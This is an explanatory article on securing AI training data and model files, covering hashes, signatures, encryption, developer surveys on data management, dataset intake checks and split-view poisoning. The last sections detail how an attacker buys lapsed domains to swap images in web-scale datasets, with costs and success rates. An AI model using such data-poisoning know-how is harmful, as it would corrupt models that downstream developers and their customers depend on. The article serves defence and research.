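# Secure storage, access and transfer of AI training data and model files

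## What AI data and model files are and how they can be harmed

AI artefacts are the files developers use to build and run AI systems: datasets, trained models, and the configuration and code around them. Securing their storage, access and transfer is a branch of computer security. Someone who can read these files may be able to steal a model or the private records used to train it, while someone who can change them may be able to alter how the model behaves or take control of a computer that opens them.

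By "model files", people usually mean the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, the plan of calculations that uses them, are enough to run the model. Training a large model from scratch costs so much that most companies are downstream developers, which build software on a model that others trained. They often get that model from a model hub, a site that offers models and datasets for download. The largest hub is Hugging Face.

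### The files in one small project

A hypothetical company that repairs heating systems wants a model to draft replies to its customers. It downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on six years of the company's e-mails and repair records. Even this small project, which takes two engineers and one rented server a few weeks, produces many files.

The raw data is an export from several office systems in several formats. It holds names, addresses, complaints, and a few card numbers that customers sent by e-mail. The engineers drop duplicates, correct wrong labels, filter out the card numbers, and set some examples aside for testing. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes the same steps and warns that someone could tamper with the data at each one. A bug in an automatic labeller can do the same damage without an attacker. By this point the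 company holds at least two copies of its customer records, and quite possibly a third, partly cleaned copy in someone's home folder.

The hub supplies the weights, in one or more large files, and a configuration file that gives the dimensions of the architecture. Tokenizer files set how the software cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Some models also need their own Python scripts to load. The engineers install a framework such as PyTorch, which does the arithmetic, from a public package site.

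Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and often of the whole training state, at one moment in the run. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for a fine-tuning tool, lists what a checkpoint folder contains when a user trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of an unchanged base model. The folder holds the adapter and its configuration, three tokenizer files, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the state of the random-number generators, a record of the data loader, and loss figures. Training and validation logs sit one level up. In TharunSivamani's *phi-2-oasst1*, a public project on Hugging Face, the adapter is 336 MB, the optimizer state is 671 MB, and the main configuration file is 755 bytes. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, which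 would explain why the optimizer state is the largest file in the folder, even though customers never need it.

Once the model is answering customers, the application logs their questions and the model's replies. There are also access tokens, which are strings that programs use as passwords. One is for the hub and one is for cloud storage, and both are quite likely stored in a plain text settings file.

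Inventories of AI assets differ in what they include. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and two kinds of programming interface. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from many other countries, adds prompts, documentation, safety assessments and logs, and tells developers to treat logs as sensitive. Neither list names access tokens, but the preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes keys in its advice on AI for cyber defence.

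Tokens belong on the list because a token gives access to everything else on it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 753 posts by developers discussing security on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. In one case, a project gave its automated tools tokens with permission to write anywhere. An attacker who compromised a single outside component could have taken over the repository and released malicious packages under the project's name.

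### Disclosure, alteration and loss

Security specialists classify harm to information by which property is lost. Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024), in *Data Confidentiality*, list these properties as confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. The same standard, as quoted in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access or use. These definitions apply whether or not the harm is intended, and Nguyen and colleagues also count both accidents and attacks.

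If the heating company leaves its raw export in a cloud folder that anyone with the link can open, it has obviously disclosed data. Disclosure of model weights is easier to underestimate. Anyone who copies the adapter gets the product the company paid for, and may also get some customers' information, because models can memorise passages of their training data and repeat them. NIST therefore advises that a model is in general as sensitive as the data behind it, which means the 336 MB adapter file needs the same care as the e-mails.

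Someone with write access to the training data could edit just fifty of the cleaned replies so that every question about refunds gets the wrong telephone number, which the model would then learn. This is data poisoning, a change to training data that makes the resulting model misbehave. An attacker who can alter the weights can change the model's behaviour directly, without going through training. Google describes attackers who modify or swap the model file during deployment, so that customers use a different model from the one the engineers tested.

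AI data and model files are often lost without an attack. According to NVIDIA's manual, when training runs inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, any files on the container's own disk disappear when it exits. If the user hasn't connected a folder on the host machine beforehand, the checkpoints are lost, along with the computing time spent producing them. Similarly, if a disk holding the only cleaned dataset fails, weeks of labelling have to be redone. A company can also lose access to files it never held. Nguyen and colleagues cite an outage of a Hugging Face service that runs models remotely, which broke the applications that relied on it.

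### At rest, in transit and in use

Where a file can be harmed depends on whether it is at rest, in transit or in use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-28* defines information at rest as information that is neither in process nor in transit, on any kind of device. TechTarget's *What is data in use?* counts data as in transit when it moves within one computer system or between systems. Data is in use when a program is working on it.

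The company's base model goes through all of these states on its first day. It is stored on the hub's servers, moves over the internet to the company's disk, and then moves into the memory of the graphics processors, where it stays in use for as long as the model answers questions. The earlier copies remain, so the same weights are soon at rest in two places and in use in a third. Protecting the disk does not protect the copy in memory.

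NIST's draft proposes top priority for protecting AI systems' data at rest and in use, and lowest priority for data in transit, where it considers standard practice enough. That seems reasonable for a download over an encrypted web connection, but less clearly so for traffic inside a training cluster or a drive that someone carries between sites. Google notes that teams keep datasets close to the processors for speed, which makes the data harder to move and protect. The ranking may change. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as reviewing comments.

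### How these files differ from ordinary ones

The most obvious difference is size. To calculate how much storage a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters (the individual weights) by the bytes used for each. At 2 bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. Transferring that much over a gigabit connection at full speed takes almost nineteen minutes, long enough that the transfer could easily be interrupted partway through.

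Checkpoints also accumulate. NVIDIA's tool keeps every intermediate checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. If the heating company trained all 70 billion weights instead of an adapter, and saved ten times, it would have 1.4 TB of weights, not counting optimizer state. A thief could use any of those copies as a working model, and the engineers will probably lose track of most of them.

People cannot detect tampering with a model's weights by reading them. Google points out that a model's behaviour depends on far too many numbers for anyone to analyse by hand, and recommends treating models as programs, in which any change can have large and unpredictable effects. Some model file formats can also carry instructions that run when someone loads the file. The UK NCSC therefore tells developers to handle weights from outside sources as untrusted code.

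Storing the weights in a safer format does not remove this problem from the other files in the folder. TharunSivamani's adapter is in safetensors, a format that holds only raw numbers and a description of them, but the optimizer state beside it is a different type of file. In another public training folder, Hugging Face flagged the optimizer, random-state and training-settings files as pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which can contain such instructions. Resuming a stranger's training run is riskier than only loading the finished weights because the engineer also opens files like these.

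Poisoned data can also keep causing harm after it is deleted, because a model that has already learned from it keeps what it learned. Google warns that a leaked credential that lets an attacker modify a dataset can affect every model trained from it. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partner agencies, extends this warning to any further models built on a compromised one. The company may need to retrain the affected models on clean data. It can identify them only if it has kept their provenance, the record of where each file came from and what people did to it.

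According to NIST, concerns about stored data matter a great deal for AI, but the remedies are the same encryption and backups that protect other software. NIST is probably right about the tools. However, ordinary practice assumes that someone will eventually notice if a file looks wrong, and hardly anyone could notice this in a file of model weights. The company therefore has to establish that it has the right file before using it.

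### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is 64 characters long whether the file is 755 bytes or 140 GB. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. After downloading the base model, the engineers compute its hash and compare it with the publisher's. If the two match, they have the same file the publisher fingerprinted.

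A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, so a dataset poisoned before then will still match. A hash also does not show who computed it, and this is where the check most easily fails. If the publisher posts the hash on the same page as the download, an attacker who has broken into that page can replace both, and the engineers' comparison will still succeed. The engineers need to get the hash by a route the attacker does not control. For later downloads, they can use a hash they recorded when they first vetted the model. That record will also help future engineers identify the base model an adapter was trained with, which they need to know because the adapter is made for that exact model.

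A digital signature shows who signed a file. The publisher signs with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. But a thief who has that key can sign anything, and a user who gets the "publisher's" public key from the attacker's page won't detect the swap. An honest publisher can also sign a bad file without knowing it. NSA wants the original version of a dataset to be signed, and each later revision to be signed by the person who made the change. UK NCSC asks developers to compute and share hashes or signatures of weights, datasets and checkpoints as soon as they have trained the model.

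Encryption, unlike either of these tools, keeps a file secret by scrambling it so that only someone with the key can read it. NSA calls AES-256 the de facto industry standard and recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. Data is harder to protect during processing because an ordinary program has to unscramble the numbers before it can calculate with them. NSA's recommendations for this include secure enclaves, which are protected areas that isolate sensitive computations. Encryption does not protect against an intruder who has stolen the key along with the file, and not every encryption method reveals tampering. It also cannot stop anyone from deleting the file, and a company that loses its own key has in effect deleted the file itself. A lost file can be recovered only from a backup.

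For the heating company, the files, threats and tasks line up like this:

| File | Main threats | Task that addresses them |
|---|---|---|
| Raw customer records | Disclosure of personal details; false or planted entries | Check the data before storing it; encrypt it; limit who can read it |
| Cleaned training and test data | Quiet edits that later models learn; loss of the labelling work | Sign each revision; limit who can write; keep backups |
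| Downloaded weights | A doctored or swapped file; code that runs on loading | Verify a signature, or a hash from a separate source; prefer safetensors; open unknown files in isolation |
| Checkpoints and adapters | Theft of the model and of traces of customer records; loss of a training run | Restrict reading; back up outside the training machine; delete surplus copies |
| Optimizer and random-state files | Code that runs on loading | Resume only from trusted runs; isolate anything else |
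| Tokenizer and configuration files | Small edits that change how the model behaves | Hash them together with the weights; review every change |
| Loading scripts and framework packages | Malicious code; known flaws in old versions | Read the scripts; fix the version in use; update when a flaw comes to light |
| Logs | Disclosure of what customers wrote | Restrict reading; delete on a schedule |
| Access tokens | Theft, alteration or deletion of everything above | Grant the narrowest permissions that work; keep tokens out of shared files; replace them after any leak |

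## How developers rank safe data management

Every task listed for the heating company takes an engineer away from the product, so whether anyone does it depends partly on how much developers think it matters. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, for which Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed downstream developers and identified eight concerns. One of these, data management, is the risk in storing, accessing and transferring AI artefacts. The researchers then asked a larger group to rate all eight concerns, and counted how often each appeared in public reports of AI going wrong. Data management ranked last in the interviews, tied for fourth in the ratings and sixth in the incident reports.

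### Interviews, survey and incidents

Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 people on Hugging Face who subscribed to its PRO plan or belonged to companies and non-profits with more than 50 users there. Seventeen booked an interview and 13 attended, but two of those interviews were discarded because they gave no useful answers. Five more people came from the researchers' professional contacts, bringing the total analysed to 16. Thirteen of the 16 build language software, and only two work on systems whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage. Only one is an open-source developer, because both discarded interviews were with open-source developers.

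Each interview took about an hour and covered choosing a model, building and testing with it, and running it for users. The researchers asked about "AI safety" without defining the term, so any developer who mentioned file storage raised the topic themselves. No new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview, which suggests the list of concerns is reasonably complete, although 16 people are too few to show how common each concern is.

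The researchers turned the interview themes into a 43-question survey and ran it on Prolific, a site where people answer research questionnaires. They recruited 130 people who worked in IT, then excluded 27 for lack of experience, 15 whose descriptions of a recent AI project and their part in it were not credible, and two who failed attention checks, leaving 86. About half had built between one and five AI products, and 47% had only one or two years' experience of deep learning. The researchers had to rely on participants' own accounts of who they were, which is the usual weakness of online panels, but asking for a project description probably screened out most people who misrepresented their experience.

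The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use, with links to news coverage. Gao and colleagues downloaded all 874 entries on 13 January 2025. Two of the researchers independently matched each entry to one or more of the eight concerns. They reached good agreement after two practice rounds (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The matches total 1,350, which means many incidents count towards more than one concern.

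### The eight concerns compared

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Rated very or extremely important | Matching incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 97% | 66 (7.6%) |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 87% | 18 (2%) |
| Content of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 96% | 4 (0.5%) |
| **Data management** | **4** | **4.35** | **84%** | **27 (3.1%)** |
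| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 87% | 242 (27.7%) |
| Reliability and robustness | 8 | 4.27 | 87% | 440 (50.3%) |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 78% | 283 (32.4%) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 81% | 270 (30.9%) |

Four of the 16 interviewees raised storage, access or transfer. One, who builds language software at a large company, wondered whether the storage method was safe, including "storage for the data and the model". Four is the lowest count in the table, but pre-training data and malicious use had only five each. The interviewees were not a random sample of developers. Even if they had been, four mentions would be consistent with anywhere from 7% to 52% of all developers raising the topic.

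The survey looks more favourable. In it, 51% of respondents called a safe data management process extremely important, and another 33% called it very important. The mean score was 4.35, so the remaining 16% must have averaged about 3, the middle of the scale, and few people seem to have considered the process unimportant.

Data management's rank among the eight depends on the measure. It ties with malicious use for fourth place by mean score. It ranks sixth by share of high ratings, behind malicious use, whose low ratings were lower and brought its mean down to the same level. The two tie for fifth by share of top ratings alone. All eight means lie within 0.35 points of each other on a five-point scale.

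Sampling error could account for most of these differences. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 84% of 86 people, that is about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 92%. Five of the other seven concerns fall inside that range. The difference between 84% and 87% is about three people.

The two concerns outside the range are the contents of the fine-tuning data and of the pre-training data. Because the same people rated every item, the comparison depends on those who rated one item highly and the other lower. If all 86 answered, about 83 rated fine-tuning data highly and about 72 rated data management highly. At most three people could then have rated data management highly but not fine-tuning data, against 14 who did the reverse. Even in that case, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about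 1% of the time. For pre-training data, the worst-case figure is about 3%. Neither result would pass a strict correction for making seven comparisons at once, so developers probably care more about what is in a dataset than about how people store and move it, but this is not certain. The shares of high ratings don't show whether developers rank data management above or below the other five concerns.

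Survey respondents rated each of the eight concerns separately rather than ranking them, so they could call all eight extremely important. Readers infer the ranking from the average ratings, and a developer with time to address only one concern might well choose differently.

Concerns with higher ratings tended to have fewer incidents. Across the eight concerns, the rank correlation between mean rating and number of incidents is about −0.7, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Reliability failures, such as driverless cars running red lights, make up half of the incidents but came sixth by mean rating. Irresponsible use has the lowest mean rating and the third-highest number of incidents. Leakage from the model has the second-highest mean rating and only 18 incidents.

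### What developers do about it

Nine of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described some kind of security practice, more than twice as many as raised storage, access or transfer as a concern. A likely explanation is that the researchers asked about AI safety, and developers think of backups and passwords as ordinary IT.

One developer at a large company installed databases on the company's own premises because of the risk of leaks. Others kept their training pipelines in-house, encrypted data and models, maintained backups, or chose carefully which checkpoints to publish. The developer who had asked about storage also built products for banks, and masked customers' sensitive details before the model received them. A masked record does less harm if it leaks from the disk or the model. Another interviewee, who works on image software, checked for malicious code in the scripts that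 load a model's parameters. The same person preferred the safetensors format to others, and a developer at a medium-sized company expected fewer attacks through it.

Survey respondents rated how often they took eight kinds of action, from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), answering separately for data concerns, model behaviour and misuse. For data concerns, following security practices averaged 3.26, tied with ensuring dataset quality and ahead of the other six. Forty-two per cent made security practices a priority, another 42% followed them regularly, and about 15% followed them only when necessary or never.

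These scores are good but hard to interpret. Security practices scored almost the same for model behaviour (3.21) and misuse (3.26), so respondents may have been describing a general habit instead of anything they do to a particular dataset or weights file. The phrase "security practices" is also so broad that a developer who encrypts every drive could give the same answer as one who has a strong password. Gao and colleagues' description of these practices mentions encryption and backups, but not hashes or signatures.

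Documentation scored much lower, at 2.79 for data concerns, the lowest of all 24 scores, and 34% of respondents did it only when necessary or never. It probably matters more for file security than the respondents realised, because a company without documentation has no provenance records to consult after a poisoning attack. Testing and refining models scored between 2.95 and 3.00 for data concerns, compared with 3.22 to 3.24 for model behaviour. This difference makes sense, because testing a chatbot's answers wouldn't reveal that a cloud folder had been left open.

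### What gets in the way

Respondents also rated how much they agreed that various difficulties held them back. Lack of staff and poor documentation of models and datasets shared the top score, 4.26 out of 5, followed by gaps in technical knowledge at 4.21. Unclear policy scored 4.01, and lack of money and time 4.00. The questions covered AI failures in general, so the scores can't show which difficulty is the biggest obstacle to a company encrypting its checkpoints.

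In the interviews, one developer at a large company described having to follow a rule against any "untrusted third-party library", but nobody had defined untrusted, so the team sometimes decided for itself. Model files raise the same problem, since a small company may have no view on whether a stranger's fine-tuned model on Hugging Face counts as trusted. Eight interviewees relied on the reputation of the company that supplied a model or dataset, and one said that many people go with Meta. Meta's reputation is reasonable evidence of how carefully it trained a model, but not that the copy on a developer's disk is the file Meta published.

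Policy also varied between workplaces. One interviewee had to encrypt datasets before transferring them because company rules required it. Another, in a small team, relied on a spoken agreement that devices holding sensitive data would not leave the office, with nothing to enforce it. Gao and colleagues present this as a contrast between a large company and a small one, but their table of participants lists the first developer's organisation as small too. The two cases are therefore better evidence that written rules change what people do than that large companies have better rules.

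They propose an evolving checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, aimed mainly at small companies and open-source projects. They concede traditional safety engineers' objection that ticking boxes cannot replace a proper hazard analysis. The objection seems weaker for file storage than elsewhere, because a question like "Is the bucket public?" has a yes-or-no answer, and a team with only a spoken agreement would benefit from having to write it down.

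### When developers have to choose

A forced ranking removes one weakness of the survey because respondents cannot rank every risk equally high. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) asked 25 AI developers in Europe to rank five privacy risks by how urgently they needed attention, with 1 as the most urgent. The study ran between June and August 2024. These developers were more experienced than the Prolific respondents, and 19 of the 25 had worked with AI for at least five years.

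Data management had an average rank of 2.76, second only to misuse through harmful applications such as deepfakes, at 2.72. Memorisation and leakage followed at 3.00, then the unintended reuse of people's prompts at 3.24, and attacks that infer private facts from a model at 3.28. These differences could easily be due to chance, so second of five isn't clearly a stronger result than fourth or sixth of eight. If all 25 developers had ranked the risks at random, each average would typically have differed from 3.00 by about 0.28, and data management's differed by 0.24. A Friedman test checks whether several people's rankings agree more than chance would explain. By this test, five equally urgent risks would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time.

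The 25 developers agreed little in their individual rankings. Seven put data management first and four put it last. Together they produced 23 different orders, about as many as 25 random draws from the 120 possible orders would give. The developers gave reasons for their answers, so they were not answering at random, but their reasons led them to different orders.

The main argument for ranking data management high, made by five participants, was that poorly stored data makes leaks and attacks easier, so securing it first helps reduce the risks that follow. Others pointed to the large amount of data that companies now collect, often on the assumption that more is always better.

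Some participants argued against giving safe data management a high priority because it is not specific to AI, which is true but has little bearing on how urgent it is. Some said that it can't prevent errors in the training procedure, or that safe storage doesn't matter if the company should never have collected the data. Others noted that a company can train on data it keeps only briefly and then delete it, leaving no store to break into. This reduces the risk of disclosure, but it also destroys the evidence an engineer would need to trace a poisoned model back to its source.

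A senior privacy engineer at a large company in Austria objected that "we do know how to do data governance", so the urgent work lies elsewhere. The engineer is right if urgent work means work that still needs new methods, and NIST's view that ordinary encryption and backups suffice for stored AI data supports this. But if it means work that companies have left undone, the neglect is worse because the remedy is known. Participants also disagreed about whether the problem is solved, since two others put data management among the hardest risks to address.

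The engineer also objected that what the model captures can matter more than the stored data, because the model lasts longer. That is a good reason to protect model files, but the category did not include them. Klymenko and colleagues described data management to participants as collecting and storing large amounts of data, with risks to the people it came from. They also asked only about privacy, so participants were unlikely to think of a stolen model or a lost training run. Their figure therefore covers a narrower subject than the survey by Gao and colleagues, and averaging the two would be misleading.

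Developers' awareness seems to have risen. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners in 2021 and found that few were aware of security and privacy risks. Klymenko and colleagues later found that their participants knew most of the 19 protective measures they were asked about, but made little use of any beyond a few familiar ones, mainly anonymisation and data cleaning.

### What developers report in public

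Nguyen and colleagues studied what developers had already written, rather than asking them for ratings or rankings. They started from models on Hugging Face with at least one like and one download, followed links in the models' documentation to projects on GitHub, and gathered about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Security keywords appeared in only about 1% of the discussions. A language model that the researchers had trained to recognise security discussions raised the share to 14%, or 312,868 posts. They then coded a sample by hand, discarding 116 posts (13%) that were not about security and leaving 753 in the study.

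Data problems were rare. Data exposure appeared in 5.98% of the coded posts and data integrity problems in 3.72%, the two lowest figures among 11 groups of issues. The most common group, at 34.53%, was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. Solutions specific to data were rarer still, with six instances across five posts (0.66%). The researchers recorded about 13 data problems for every data solution, compared with fewer than three problems per solution for system and software issues.

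Nguyen and colleagues' categories do not match storage, access and transfer, so the ranking does not show that developers seldom have trouble with stored files. Much of what they count as data exposure happens while a model is running. In one thread, users of a Llama model reported receiving what might be fragments of other people's conversations. In another, developers objected to software that sent their documents to a web service without telling them. The data integrity category is closer to storage, access and transfer. It includes a report that a popular tool was downloading a dataset full of links to phishing sites, and another that someone running a project on untrusted machines could alter its data.

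The researchers classified several problems with files outside the data category. They placed unsafe deserialization, the loading of files that can run code, under software and recorded 85 instances of it, more than the 77 in the whole data category. Deployment faults, which include servers that users had unknowingly opened to the internet, appeared in 21.65% of posts. The six data solutions remove names and other personal details from text or filter model output. Measures that protect stored files, such as access controls and safer server settings, are in other categories. Depending on which codes one includes, problems with storing, opening and accessing AI files affect between a few per cent and well over a fifth of the posts.

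The sample also overrepresents Hugging Face, which supplied 368 of the 753 coded posts (49%) but under 3% of the full set of 312,868 security discussions. GitHub users seem likely to report different problems because the site is for code, so the percentages for the full set could be noticeably different.

### Experts on harm to society

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and more recent study, but it ranks AI risks instead. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses).

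The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The storage of data and models is not among them, and was very unlikely to be, because the scale measures harm to society. A breach at the heating company could ruin the company and still count as a small harm. The theft of a very capable model might do more harm, because the thief could use it for cyberattacks, but that harm would appear in the ranking under cyberattacks instead of theft.

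The experts also thought that the makers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, bear the most responsibility for these risks, while AI users and the general public are the most exposed to them. The downstream developers in the other studies fall between these groups, because they are responsible for their customers' records but depend on others for the model weights.

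### Why the measures disagree

The heating company example helps to show why these numbers differ. Suppose its raw customer records leak through an open link. An engineer there who takes part in a survey will give safe data management a 5, and quite possibly give everything else in the survey a 5 too. The same engineer would be unlikely to describe the leak on GitHub, where customers and competitors could read about it. The incident database would include the leak only if someone outside the company found out, linked it to AI and submitted it.

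In the example of the poisoned refund replies, customers and perhaps a newspaper would notice the chatbot giving out a wrong telephone number. A researcher reading the newspaper's report would reasonably classify this as a reliability failure, unless the report explained how the error got in. Some of the 440 reliability failures may have begun this way, but there is no way to tell how many.

A failed disk that destroys the only good checkpoint harms nobody outside the company and would not make the news. A thief who copies the adapter leaves the original in place, so the company may never find out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the database is user-facing and that data-related failures are therefore less reported. Their 3.1% is a share of publicised incidents. Calculating a probability would also require the number of AI systems running and the number of storage failures that stayed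 private, and the database contains neither figure. The missing data also doesn't justify assuming that many failures stayed private.

Public discussions are biased towards problems that stop work. Developers post about incompatible software because it produces an immediate error message and someone on GitHub may know the fix. An overly broad access permission causes no error and makes work run more smoothly until somebody abuses it. Formal reporting covers even fewer problems. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected referred to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

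The interviews have a different bias. When asked what worried them about AI safety, 13 of the 16 developers mentioned harmful or biased output, which is what the phrase brings to mind and what users complain about. Developers may leave out file storage because another department handles it or because it seems too ordinary to mention. The nine who described security practices had evidently thought about the subject, though most did not raise it as a concern.

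All of these figures also average over very different companies. Several European participants said their ranking depended on context and that data management matters more to an enterprise than to an individual. The developer working for banks had customers who put privacy first. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a public model on public text has little that could leak and can download most of it again. The heating company has far more to lose, so the contents of its engineers' own folders are a better guide to how much care the files need than the average rating given by 86 other people.

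## Checking datasets before they are stored or used

The heating company now wants a model that recognises boiler parts in customers' photos, but its own records contain too few pictures to train one. An engineer finds a public dataset of labelled photos and could copy it to the training server within an hour. However, someone may have changed the pictures since the publisher collected them, and a malicious file in the dataset could give an attacker control of the server. The engineer needs to check the dataset before anyone stores it with the company's other data or trains on it.

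### The intake procedure

The engineer first finds out who published the dataset, who maintains it now, how the photos were collected, and which version is official. NSA advises using authoritative sources where possible, and suggests requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A small company is unlikely to get one from a volunteer on a model hub. But in half an hour of reading, the engineer may find that the dataset is a copy of someone else's, with no explanation of what changed, and can then look for the original.

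The engineer downloads the files to an isolated machine or container with no access to the customer records, the training server or the company's tokens. Before any program opens the files, the engineer computes their hashes and compares them with the publisher's. If the hashes differ, either the transfer corrupted the files or someone changed them, and the engineer should stop until the publisher can explain the difference.

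Matching hashes show only that these are the publisher's files, so the engineer still has to inspect the content. A program in the isolated area can count the records, list the file types, find duplicates and flag records that differ statistically from the rest. NSA recommends this kind of anomaly detection and tells organisations not to store suspicious data. Someone should also look through a sample. Neither method would reliably find the poisoned refund replies described earlier, because a polite, fluent reply with one wrong telephone number looks normal. An engineer could find all fifty by comparing every telephone number with the company's real ones, but would have to think of that check first.

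If the dataset passes, the engineer signs the accepted version so that a training program can later confirm it is reading the same files. Finally, the engineer records the provenance: the source, version, date and hashes, what was checked and removed, and who approved the result. NSA recommends a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. If someone later resizes the photos, their hashes change, so the resized version needs its own entry.

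### Split-view poisoning

Comparing hashes is harder when the download contains no images. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images costs too much or because privacy and copyright rules restrict sharing them. Each user runs a program that downloads the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker can exploit the time between the publisher's visit to an address and the user's.

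Suppose the boiler index lists 300 photos on a plumber's website. The plumber retires and stops paying for the domain name, which goes back on sale. An attacker finds the addresses in the public index, buys the domain name and puts different pictures at all 300. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset receives the attacker's pictures with the plumber's captions. This is called split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different pictures for the same entry. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but can't change the captions, so has to look for domains whose captions suit the attack.

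The attack is cheap. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two indexes of hundreds of millions of images. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset in the study, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can also be vulnerable. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were on sale for under $1,000 in total the day it was released. The NSA repeats the $60 and $1,000 figures and considers the attack a viable threat even from people with few resources.

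Buying a lapsed domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download it. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received. To exclude search engines, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and met several other conditions. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message instead of images, so the experiment did no harm.

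The researchers tested the attack by training a model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 entries with that word in the caption (0.00025% of the dataset) and replaced their pictures with a single unrelated one. The model gave the unrelated picture the false label for 60% of the targets. A similar attempt to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsuitable for work succeeded for 90%. These tests show that the attack works without control of the captions, but ten targets per test are too few for precise success rates.

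The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains with both new owners and changed pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, an older index of 3.3 million images, but it belonged to a speculator who was using it to show adverts. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could easily have missed a small attack because they sampled only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed picture.

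### What a hash in the index can catch

The publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a hash of each picture to the index on the day of collection. A year later, the engineer's program downloads the pictures, computes their hashes and compares them. The shortened hashes in this example are invented:

| Photo | What the engineer receives | Hash in the index | Hash of the download | Result |
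|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauge | The original file | 3fa1… | 3fa1… | Keep |
| Expansion tank | An attacker's picture from a bought domain | e41d… | 77a8… | Discard |
| Thermostat | The original picture, which the website has since compressed | b720… | 09ce… | Discard |
| Circulation pump | A photo from a page the engineer has just found | None | 5d13… | Nothing to compare |

The attacker who bought the domain cannot edit the index, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash. The program can therefore safely discard the expansion tank picture automatically. But it also discards the thermostat picture, which is a good photo, because compression changed its hash.

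These harmless changes are very common. Carlini and colleagues compared the pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million addresses, 2.9 million still returned a picture, but only 1.1 million of those pictures had the original hash. A user who rejected pictures with changed hashes would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless, since the search for bought domains had found so little. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes to a picture, would let the user keep most of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

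After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, released SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and three large datasets published after the researchers first announced the attack had no hashes. Even when hashes are published, download scripts may not check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

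The conference reviewers who accepted the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Their reply is convincing for anyone deciding whether to trust a download, since an old weakness does as much damage as a new one. They also suggest that the weakness persists because many people prefer an accurate model trained on all the pictures to a secure one trained on a third of them.

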